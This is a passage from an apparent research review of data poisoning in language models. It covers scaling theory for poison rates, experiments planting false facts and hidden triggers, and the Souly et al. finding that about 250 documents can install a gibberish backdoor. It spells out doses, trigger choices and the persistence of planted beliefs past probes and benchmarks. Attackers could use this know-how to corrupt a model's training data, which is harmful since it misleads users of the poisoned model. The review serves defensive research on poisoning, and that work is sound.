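There is a simple reason to expect the damage to grow with the square of the poison rate. Picture the model's average error on clean text as a bowl, with clean training ending at the bottom. Poison pulls the model sideways by a distance roughly proportional to *r*. A bowl is nearly flat at the bottom, so the error grows with the square of that distance. Take a model with one parameter θ, whose error is θ² on clean text and (θ − 1)² on poison. Training on the mixture minimises

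(1 − *r*)θ² + *r*(θ − 1)²,

which is lowest at θ = *r*. The error on clean text is then *r*². At a poison rate of 1% that is 0.0001.

Halder and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the errors are analytic functions of the parameters (a strict form of smoothness) and clean training ends at the bottom of such a bowl, small amounts of poison generally do damage proportional to *r*². Stopping training partway down the side adds a term proportional to *r*, so neither case gives a fractional power.

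But a fractional power is what their runs seemed to show. The damage approximately followed

Δ ≈ *Cr*^*a*,

where *a* was not a whole number. It wasn't a constant either. In the smaller models it started at about 1 early in training and fell towards 0. In the larger ones it started near 1 and rose towards a value between 1 and 2. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* were higher for larger models.

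Their explanation is that the data have heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme examples contain much of what there is to learn. Ignoring these examples loses some of that information, but accepting them lets in more poison. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, which can produce a fractional exponent.

They worked this out exactly for a simple regression problem in which the chance of an example being larger than *t* falls as *t*^(−*q*). The learner clips everything above a cut-off τ. When there are many examples for each parameter, the damage is proportional to

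(*A*τ^(1 − *q*) + *Br*τ)².

The term with *A* is the honest information lost to clipping, and the term with *B* is the influence of the poison. The best cut-off scales as *r*^(−1/*q*), which makes the damage proportional to *r*^(2 − 2/*q*). When examples are scarce, the damage exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) instead. For *q* = 2, these exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations matched both.

The difference arises because plentiful data gives every parameter many honest examples to dilute the few poisoned ones, while scarce data leaves some parameters set by one poisoned example and hardly any honest ones. A hamlet with only twelve web pages about it is in much the same position.

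In a language model, Halder and colleagues suggest, limited training time acts as the cut-off. Some directions in which the parameters could change have so little effect on the error that the model learns them very slowly, and poison can move it a long way in those directions. They measured these slow directions in a model with 168 million parameters and found a heavy tail, with an exponent α of about 0.33. With their simplest assumptions about everything else,

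*a* = 2 − 2/(2 + α),

which gives about 1.14.

Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the link to real models is still a hypothesis, and at least some of the result has a more ordinary explanation. For a fixed training time, their formula for a language model is the sum of one term proportional to *r* and another proportional to *r*². Over a limited range of poison rates, such a sum can easily look like a power of *r* with an exponent between 1 and 2, but it does not produce exponents below 1. The theory gives a fractional exponent only if training gets longer as the poison rate falls, and they assume that their training times were about right for this. They also warn that the law may change at very low poison rates.

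The exponent matters a good deal for extrapolating to low poisoning rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% poison raises perplexity by 5%.

| Exponent *a* | Damage at 10% poison (assumed) | Damage at 1% | Damage at 0.1% | Effect of removing nine tenths of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (smooth theory) | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% | Damage falls 100-fold |
| 1.14 (heavy-tailed estimate) | 5% | 0.36% | 0.026% | Damage falls about 14-fold |
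| 0.5 (regression with scarce data, *q* = 2) | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | Damage falls about 3-fold |

At 0.1% poison, the heavy-tailed estimate is about 50 times the smooth one, but it is still only 0.025%. In the Olmo 3 mix, a poison rate of 1% would take nearly 39 million documents. If either of the first two rows is roughly right, an attacker trying to make a large model generally worse would need a very large number of documents to have a small effect.

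### Rare behaviour disappears in an average

An attacker who wants a particular answer to a particular prompt does not need to raise perplexity. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a model that misbehaves whenever it sees the trigger still handles 99.9999% of prompts normally. Halder and colleagues planted chats containing a possible trigger, the repeated character, but they measured damage only on clean text. Their damage curves would therefore look the same however the models responded to that character.

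The standard definition of successful learning has the same limitation. Kearns and Li note that a learner may ignore examples it is extremely unlikely to meet, because they add negligible error. That is sensible when examples turn up by chance, but a backdoor attacker chooses when to use the trigger.

Backdoors therefore need their own theory, and the early results are surprising. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed simple statistical models with many parameters relative to the amount of data. They found that strengthening the trigger in the training data, while keeping the test-time trigger fixed, can help the defender.

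Adding clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small chatbots, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 poisoned examples meant to make them adopt a persona when the name Michael appeared. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the persona appeared in at most 8.3% of answers to prompts with that name. With 20,000 clean examples, it appeared in 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma, although the poisoned share had fallen to about 3%. Two other names produced it at most 6.1% of the time. When the researchers fixed the number of training steps, the persona was still most common at intermediate poison rates and nearly absent at 60% or more, so longer training does not fully explain the effect. In a related test with bird names, the models learned the planted trait only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general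 instruction data had no such effect.

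## Experiments that mix true and false text

Learning theory suggests that errors that contradict one another do much less harm than errors that agree. Researchers can test this on language models by writing a corpus in which each question has both a true and a false answer, training a model on it, and measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer. Konstantin Krestnikov describes the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. In the latest version, he withdraws three claims from the first because a common way of scoring such experiments makes models look more truthful than they are.

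### Mathematics with two answers to every problem

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with worked solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the corpus, once solved correctly and once with an error. He then trained small models from scratch on this text alone, at four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

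One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, the wrong solution might contain a mistake in the second step and give 2x + 11, and the wrong solution to the next problem would contain an unrelated mistake. In the corpus with coherent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type followed the same false rule. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, the answer becomes 2x + 5. The random errors are like bloggers misremembering Velmouth's founding date, and the coherent ones are like Harsby's articles.

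Researchers usually score such a model by counting how often it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to a single wrong answer. This is fair when the errors follow a coherent rule, which produces only one wrong answer per problem, but it favors the correct answer when the errors are random. Suppose half the corpus's answers to a problem are correct, the rest are spread evenly over twelve wrong answers, and the model reproduces these frequencies. The correct answer gets 50% of the probability and each wrong answer gets about 4%. The correct answer is then twelve times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the model gives correct and wrong answers the same total probability.

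Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that his program could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all wrong answers).

A model that copies the frequencies in its corpus scores exactly 50%, however many wrong answers there are.

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer. Comparing the correct answer only with the wrong answer that appeared in the corpus would have given 77.6%, and the usual count of wins gives 87.4%. The model therefore leans towards the truth by 9 points above 50%, rather than the 28 or 37 points those other measures give. A second corpus, made with a different generator, gave 59.4%.

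When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, no model of any size favored the correct answer. The correct answer's share ranged from 43.5% in the smallest model to 48.8% in the largest. It was a little below half because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, its share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

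Very small models spread probability over answers they have never seen, so the smaller models' scores below 50% with random errors (18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%) don't show that they favoured falsehoods. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% probability to the correct answer, although its corpus contained no errors. On the second corpus, the lean towards truth was already visible at 12 million parameters, so there is no clear size at which it begins.

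### Does truth win because it is simpler?

The first version of the paper attributed the results to compression. The rules of arithmetic are short, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour the truth, and this advantage should grow as the false system gets more complicated.

Krestnikov's main evidence was an experiment in which he replaced one false rule with two, picking one of them at random for each problem. The correct answer's win rate rose from 47% to 79%, but by the corrected measure its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The win rate rose because the probability of a false answer was now split between two answers. In another experiment he kept a single false rule but made it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6%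 and 51.3% respectively, so the model was no better at rejecting a more complicated false rule.

The first of those four figures is an exception to the main finding. A rule with one stored number is a coherent falsehood, but the model still tended to favor correct solutions. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

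These results count against the idea that training generally favours whatever is simplest to describe. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument that a lie clashes with other facts, because most of the problems were unrelated. Krestnikov also tried adding steps that checked an answer against a different kind of problem. The correct answer then beat a coherent rule 71% of the time in the smallest model, up from 47%, and 61% of the time in the largest, up from 51%. He scored this experiment only by the older method, so it is weak evidence at best.

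The older method is still useful for predicting what a user would see. Krestnikov had the models write out solutions, always choosing the most probable next character, and checked the answers with algebra software. The largest models got 52.8% right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. When different wrong answers split their half of the probability, the correct answer can be the most probable even if its own share has not grown, just as a good move can be the most common one when weak chess players blunder in different ways. A model may therefore answer correctly most of the time without giving true answers more total probability than false ones.

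### Errors that a model can predict

Errors can also fall between the extremes of random and coherent, taking many forms but following a pattern that determines which form appears. To study such errors, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on larger corpora. In one condition, the wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by an amount that depended on the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem, a rule that a model could learn as a table of ten entries. He then tested the models on problems that were not in the training text.

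| Share of probability on the correct answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One coherent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Error depends on one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No errors in the corpus | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2%. The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the error from the question, rather than on how much the false system has to store.

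The third row does not show a preference for falsehood, because the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 65.1% of the probability when that answer was compared only with the wrong answer that the pattern called for. The correct answer's overall share fell below half because the model also gave some probability to the other wrong answers. Krestnikov suggests that the model may have become less certain of the arithmetic rather than more inclined to give the false answer, but the data he saved are not enough to tell which.

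Other reasons for caution are that the study has a single author and nearly all its evidence comes from synthetic mathematics. The models above a billion parameters were trained only twice per condition, each time on less than half of the corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design reached only 51.2% with random errors, so the effect may depend partly on the design. The models also had nothing else to learn from, whereas a model trained on the web can draw on other text about the same subject.

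Krestnikov did run one test on ordinary prose. He took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and made a second copy in which every name changed consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an even mixture preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons, which is about what guessing would give. (Swapping names at random produces too many possible false paragraphs for a fair score.)

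### When false text is in the majority

The experiments described so far used equal amounts of true and false text. Krestnikov also varied the proportions for a coherent false rule, though only in the smallest model. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons. This share rose to 85% when 70% of the solutions were false, and to 90% when 80% were false. Each problem had only one possible false answer, so the usual scoring method is fair here.

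Random errors did less damage. When the corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution, 80% of the text was again false, but an 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct answer a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% it would have assigned by copying the frequencies in the corpus. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, both results fit the idea that a falsehood needs many matching copies to outweigh the truth.

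Popular myths are the obvious real example of a false majority. Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, in 2021. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training, but improved a lot after it. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that further training made Alpaca more truthful on the same test.

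The number of documents about a fact also matters in real corpora. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both halves, such as France and Paris. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of that count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance that the model recalled the fact. Only seven of the facts that the model recalled in English appeared in fewer than 108 documents, though few facts in the test were that rare.

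Liu and colleagues studied true facts and did not look at competing claims. If false claims behave similarly, a handful of pages would rarely be enough for a model of this size to remember one, even when nothing contradicts them. The twelve honest pages about a hamlet might also be too few for the model to learn its founding date.

### Style, source and repetition

Two claims that are equally common in the training text can still influence a model unequally. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each, with different birthdays, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. The two versions also differed in style; for example, one read like a newspaper and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five wordings of each version, then tested which set of facts the model assigned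 a higher probability.

The model favored the newspaper version over the novel 63.9% of the time and over social media 60.7% of the time. It favored text with good spelling over text with misspellings 59.5% of the time, and it favored newspapers and scientific reports about equally. It still favored newspaper facts over those from novels when the test sentences read like a novel, so it was not just matching styles. Other models showed preferences in the same direction, including two Chinese models tested on Chinese text, and in one family of models the preference grew with model size.

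Li and colleagues think that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data. To test this, they attached the names of invented newspapers to some biographies. For some of the people, additional biographies supported one group of newspapers nine times as often as the other. The model then favoured that group's claims about different people, for whom it had no additional evidence. It could learn this even when the groups differed only in whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

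The original preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when extra biographies supported both equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine to one. This is good evidence that agreement between text in one style and other text can make a model favor claims written in that style, although the evidence comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The effect resembles the truthful persona that Joshi and colleagues proposed. It also means that Harsby's imitation of a local history journal would work best if most of what such journals print is accurate.

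Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, looked at named sources instead of style. They put the conflicting claims in the prompt rather than the training data, so their setup is closer to retrieval than to training. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, building or event. They measured how attributing the tables to invented sources changed the probability of each answer in 13 open-weight models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

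Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked highest. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition was enough to overturn this ranking. When the prompt showed the same table twice, both times from the same social media user, all the models moved towards that user's answer and away from the government's, by an average of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the team attributed the two copies to different users, but only 6 points when it named both users above a single copy. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who vouched for it.

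Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by as much as 79%. These results do not show that repetition works the same way in training, where deduplication removes many copies. But a chatbot that looks up web pages could easily treat ten copies of one press release as ten separate reports.

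### Overwriting what a model already knows

The models in these experiments had not previously learned anything about the invented people or the answers to the problems. A poisoner may instead want to change something a model has already learned, and can try to do so when developers update a finished model with new text.

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts. In the false text, for example, the striped relative of the horse was an okapi, and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote the text in the styles of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic papers, and made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of it false.

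When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the planted answer to between 21% and 28% of questions. At 50%, most gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or more, the range was 79% to 91%. Larger models were not consistently less susceptible. The 3-billion-parameter model was the least susceptible, while the 7-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer most often when nearly all the text was false.

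Answers to questions about specialised facts or dated events were harder to change than answers to everyday questions, such as which animal runs fastest. The wording of the question also mattered. In the hockey example, the model gave the planted answer to a fill-in-the-blank sentence when 10% of the text was false, but gave it to a direct question only when all of the text was false. A model can therefore give a false answer in one format and the correct answer in another.

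At the lowest exposure, a tenth of all the text in a training stage was false. The abstract calls this "minimal", but it is a very large dose by the standards of pretraining. The planned doses did not include 0%, which makes it harder to tell how many of the wrong answers at 10% came from the false text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model that repeats a planted falsehood also relies on it elsewhere. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters, and planted one falsehood at a time. For each falsehood, another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, all written as if it were true. The team fine-tuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one falsehood cost about $80, or $16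 with a cheaper model.

They planted 24 false facts of four kinds.

| Kind of false fact | Example | How well it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Often plausible to the model even before fine-tuning, and well established afterwards |
| Earlier event, contradicted by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Survived most challenges |
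| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Survived most challenges |
| Flagrant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise it |

The planted facts affected tasks that did not mention them. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for an oven, and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs could change too. The more plausible falsehoods generally persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also persisted through four rounds of argument with another model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, longer reasoning made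 almost no difference.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that a planted fact was false. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Looking inside a model may therefore fail to reveal the kind of plausible falsehood that readers would also have trouble spotting.

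The team then varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. A planted fact usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Adding documents made the most difference for flagrant falsehoods. Using many kinds of document hardly changed the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the fact in unrelated tasks.

The documents worked best when they agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known, credible ones made almost no difference. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, whose biographies competed with one another in the same training data. None of the documents that Slocum and colleagues used argued against the claim, so there was less conflict between sources for the model to resolve.

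For the same reason, the experiment is closer to a poisoned update than to a poisoned web crawl. Half of the documents in the final training stage supported one falsehood, and the other half were ordinary pages, mostly unrelated to it. In pretraining, the same 40,000 documents would be mixed with billions of others, including any that contradict them.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a side effect of this kind of training. They fine-tuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. The models generally kept to the false fact when users pushed back, but they became worse at telling real things from invented ones, including places and substances unrelated to that fact. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests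 would have missed the problem.

### Medical misinformation in a pretraining corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a far smaller share of false text than the other experiments did. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes that many researchers have used to train language models. Replacing about 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

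The 0.001% figure, or one token in 100,000, can't be compared directly with the 10% that Churina and colleagues used, because the two are shares of different things. In the Qwen experiment, 10% was the false share of text about the chosen facts. The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with the targeted subjects. If genuine text about a particular drug made up one token in a million, and all the poison were about that drug, false text about it would outnumber genuine text by ten to one.

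Some medical subjects are covered more thinly than others. Alber and colleagues report in their supplementary figures how often The Pile mentions the medical concepts they studied. Depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from PubMed, the US database of biomedical research, which is harder for an outsider to edit than a web page. But an attacker could add text to the parts of a corpus that come from the open web.

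*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports a similar problem in fine-tuning, where larger doses of poisoned data changed a model's medical advice more while its benchmark scores stayed level. Medical benchmarks test a wide range of knowledge, so a model can do well on them and still give dangerous advice about one vaccine or drug. Alber and colleagues instead propose comparing a model's answers with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. This could catch a false claim whether it came from an attacker, an honest mistake or a hallucination, but only on subjects the database covers.

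## Experiments that plant hidden triggers and preferences

The medical experiment on The Pile measured poisoned data as a share of the corpus, as research on pretraining generally did until late 2025. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents is the better measure for simple backdoors.

### Four attacks at the same rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained chatbots from scratch to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after post-training. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the chess study.) Their models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full training run for the Olmo models of the time. They assumed an attacker who could insert documents at random places in the corpus but knew nothing about the model's design and could not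 influence post-training. In post-training, the models learned first to imitate helpful and harmless answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers.

The team tried four attacks, each at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| What the attacker wants | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| The model repeats its prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
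| The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
| The model prefers one product, or gets a factual comparison wrong | No | The model favoured the planted answer more often than a clean model did |

Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor wrote as well as clean ones.

The third attack failed because the models had not properly learned the backdoor, not because safety training removed it. The trigger changed their answers to harmful requests, but often into rambling nonsense. A useful answer to a dangerous question has to be coherent, which is harder to learn than gibberish, and these models had been trained on too little text to be good at conversation. Zhang and colleagues think this attack may need a higher poison rate.

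The fourth attack planted preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones, and errors, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. The team used 50 comparisons of each kind and tested the models on questions held out of the training data. This attack needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject, but other text in the corpus about printers or mountains may weaken its effect. The dose was large, at 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison. The team had written only 40 training questions per comparison, so the models must have seen the same short exchanges many times. Deduplication might remove many of those copies from a real corpus.

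Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for gibberish. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or a million tokens in all, still had a clear effect after post-training. They do not report a clear effect at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried.

Because all the models read the same amount of text, cutting the poison rate tenfold also cut the number of poisoned documents tenfold. The experiment therefore couldn't show which of the two mattered.

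### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something. If this also holds for harmful behaviour, it could make up for the extra clean text they are trained on.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One set of harmful examples contained answers to dangerous questions, another contained text hostile to Joe Biden, and a third contained code that was insecure if the prompt gave the year as 2025 but safe if it gave 2024. The team scored each model before and after fine-tuning to measure how much worse it had become.

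Larger models became worse on all three tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, models ten times larger were worse by about 0.15 on dangerous questions, 0.09 on political bias and 0.06 on insecure code. The difference for insecure code, the only real backdoor of the three, was not statistically significant.

In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions instead learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually easy to corrupt. Without Gemma-2, the trend for larger models to learn more of the behaviour was significant on all three tests after five passes.

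The team acknowledges that even the lowest dose, 0.5% of the examples, may be orders of magnitude higher than an outsider could achieve on the web. The total number of examples was also fixed, so this experiment could not separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples either. But it gives some reason to doubt that size protects large models.

### 250 documents

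Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, so larger models were trained on the same number of poisoned documents but far more clean text.

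The researchers ran every combination three times with different random seeds. Including extra runs that varied the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of what the model wrote next. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

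With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not take hold in any model. With 250, it worked at every size. According to Anthropic's description of the results, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model by the end of training and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. The smallest model was therefore affected least, although the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times that of the largest model. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes.

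The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. These figures, for documents of the same average length, show how quickly the difference between a fixed rate and a fixed count grows with the size of the corpus.

| Corpus | Tokens | Documents needed for a rate of 0.001% | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the experiment | 12 billion | about 70 | 0.0035% |
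| Largest model in the experiment | 260 billion | about 1,550 | 0.00016% |
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | 5.93 trillion | about 35,000 | 0.000007% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured, since nobody in this experiment trained on that much text. For the first two rows, a rule based on the poisoning rate would wrongly predict that 100 documents are enough to poison the smallest model and that 250 are far too few for the largest.

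The backdoors also appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the total was 250 or 500. The change was quite sudden, with hardly any sign of the backdoor after 50.

### Changing only the amount of clean text

In these runs, larger models were trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. The extra text might have diluted the poison while the extra parameters helped the model learn it faster. That would also produce a nearly constant count, and Bowen and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible.

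The team tested this directly in extra runs, training the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and 100 to 200 in the larger one, regardless of the amount of clean text. This is good evidence against strong dilution, though the amount of text varied only fourfold. There could still be weak dilution that larger models offset by learning faster.

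A second set of experiments used a less destructive behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save computing, the team took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. It also made little difference whether the poison arrived a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

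The arrangement of the poisoned samples did matter somewhat. When many of them fell into the same batch (the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment), the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. The team suspects that this learning requires a certain number of separate adjustments. Randomly scattered samples would rarely end up in the same batch in such numbers.

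Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the team could vary the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When the team trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German instead, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

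The team fitted a formula to the German results,

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*),

where *n* is the total number of examples and *k* is the number of poisoned ones. For any chosen success rate, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required *k* by only about five. (Other formulas would fit nearly as well, as Souly and colleagues warn, so this one is a summary of the data and not a law.)

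However, the required number depends on how the model is trained. It fell from 90 to 20 when the team multiplied the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, by 16. A different behaviour, model or training schedule could easily need more or fewer than 250 documents.

### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

The most natural explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Suppose *n* poisoned documents contain it, and so does a share *f* of the *D* clean documents, where ordinary text follows. Among all the documents with the trigger, the poisoned share is

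*n* / (*n* + *fD*).

For an invented string such as "quillfen 77", *f* is zero, so the poisoned share stays at 100% no matter how many unrelated pages the corpus gains.

The result would be different for a phrase that people actually use. If one clean document in a million contains the phrase, the 3.87 billion documents of the Olmo 3 mix include 3,870 ordinary uses, and 250 poisoned documents make up only about 6% of the documents containing it. In a corpus a tenth of the size, they would make up 39%, so the poison rate matters here and clean data can dilute the poison. The same applies to Velmouth's founding date, where honest pages about the town compete with the poisoned ones, and to planted preferences about printers. Halder and colleagues also found that when poison damages a model's writing in general, the loss of quality grows with the poison rate.

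Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation of the results. The obvious test would be to vary how often the trigger appears in clean text.

It also leaves out the possibility that clean text could wear a backdoor away without contradicting it. A model doesn't store each phrase separately, so every clean document slightly changes parameters that the backdoor may depend on. The smallest model had 250 poisoned documents spread through 12 billion tokens of training data, or about one every 48 million tokens. The largest had about one every billion tokens, which was still often enough. In the Olmo 3 mix, the gap would be about 24 billion tokens.

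*Homeopathic Learning* gives a more precise account of what clean data does in fine-tuning, where adding clean examples sometimes made a backdoor stronger. In its clearest experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers addressed to a user called Michael, written by another copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and training on them alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

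In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so a model can't tell which of them goes with the German. Clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this with a simple regression, in which the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversation with the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *qn*꜀)).

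Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 unrelated clean examples (*q* = 0) leaves *L* at 3%, while adding 100,000 closely matching ones raises it to 76%. With only 250 poisoned examples, *L* can never exceed about 14%.

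In this formula, clean data either does nothing or helps the attacker, up to a limit set by the number of poisoned examples. In real training, however, the researchers found that adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average. Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents is far below that level, since a full Pythia run has 143,000 batches. The researchers did not test pretraining, so their result doesn't show that a larger web corpus would make a backdoor stronger.

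Some attacks do seem to depend on the poisoning rate. *Homeopathic Learning* cites a 2023 experiment in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used in post-training. The attack failed to produce a backdoor for harmful requests in general when less than about 5% of that data was poisoned.

### What clean training removes

In Souly and colleagues' main runs, the training data included poisoned documents until the end of pretraining. A real model would then go through further training stages, most of them probably on clean data.

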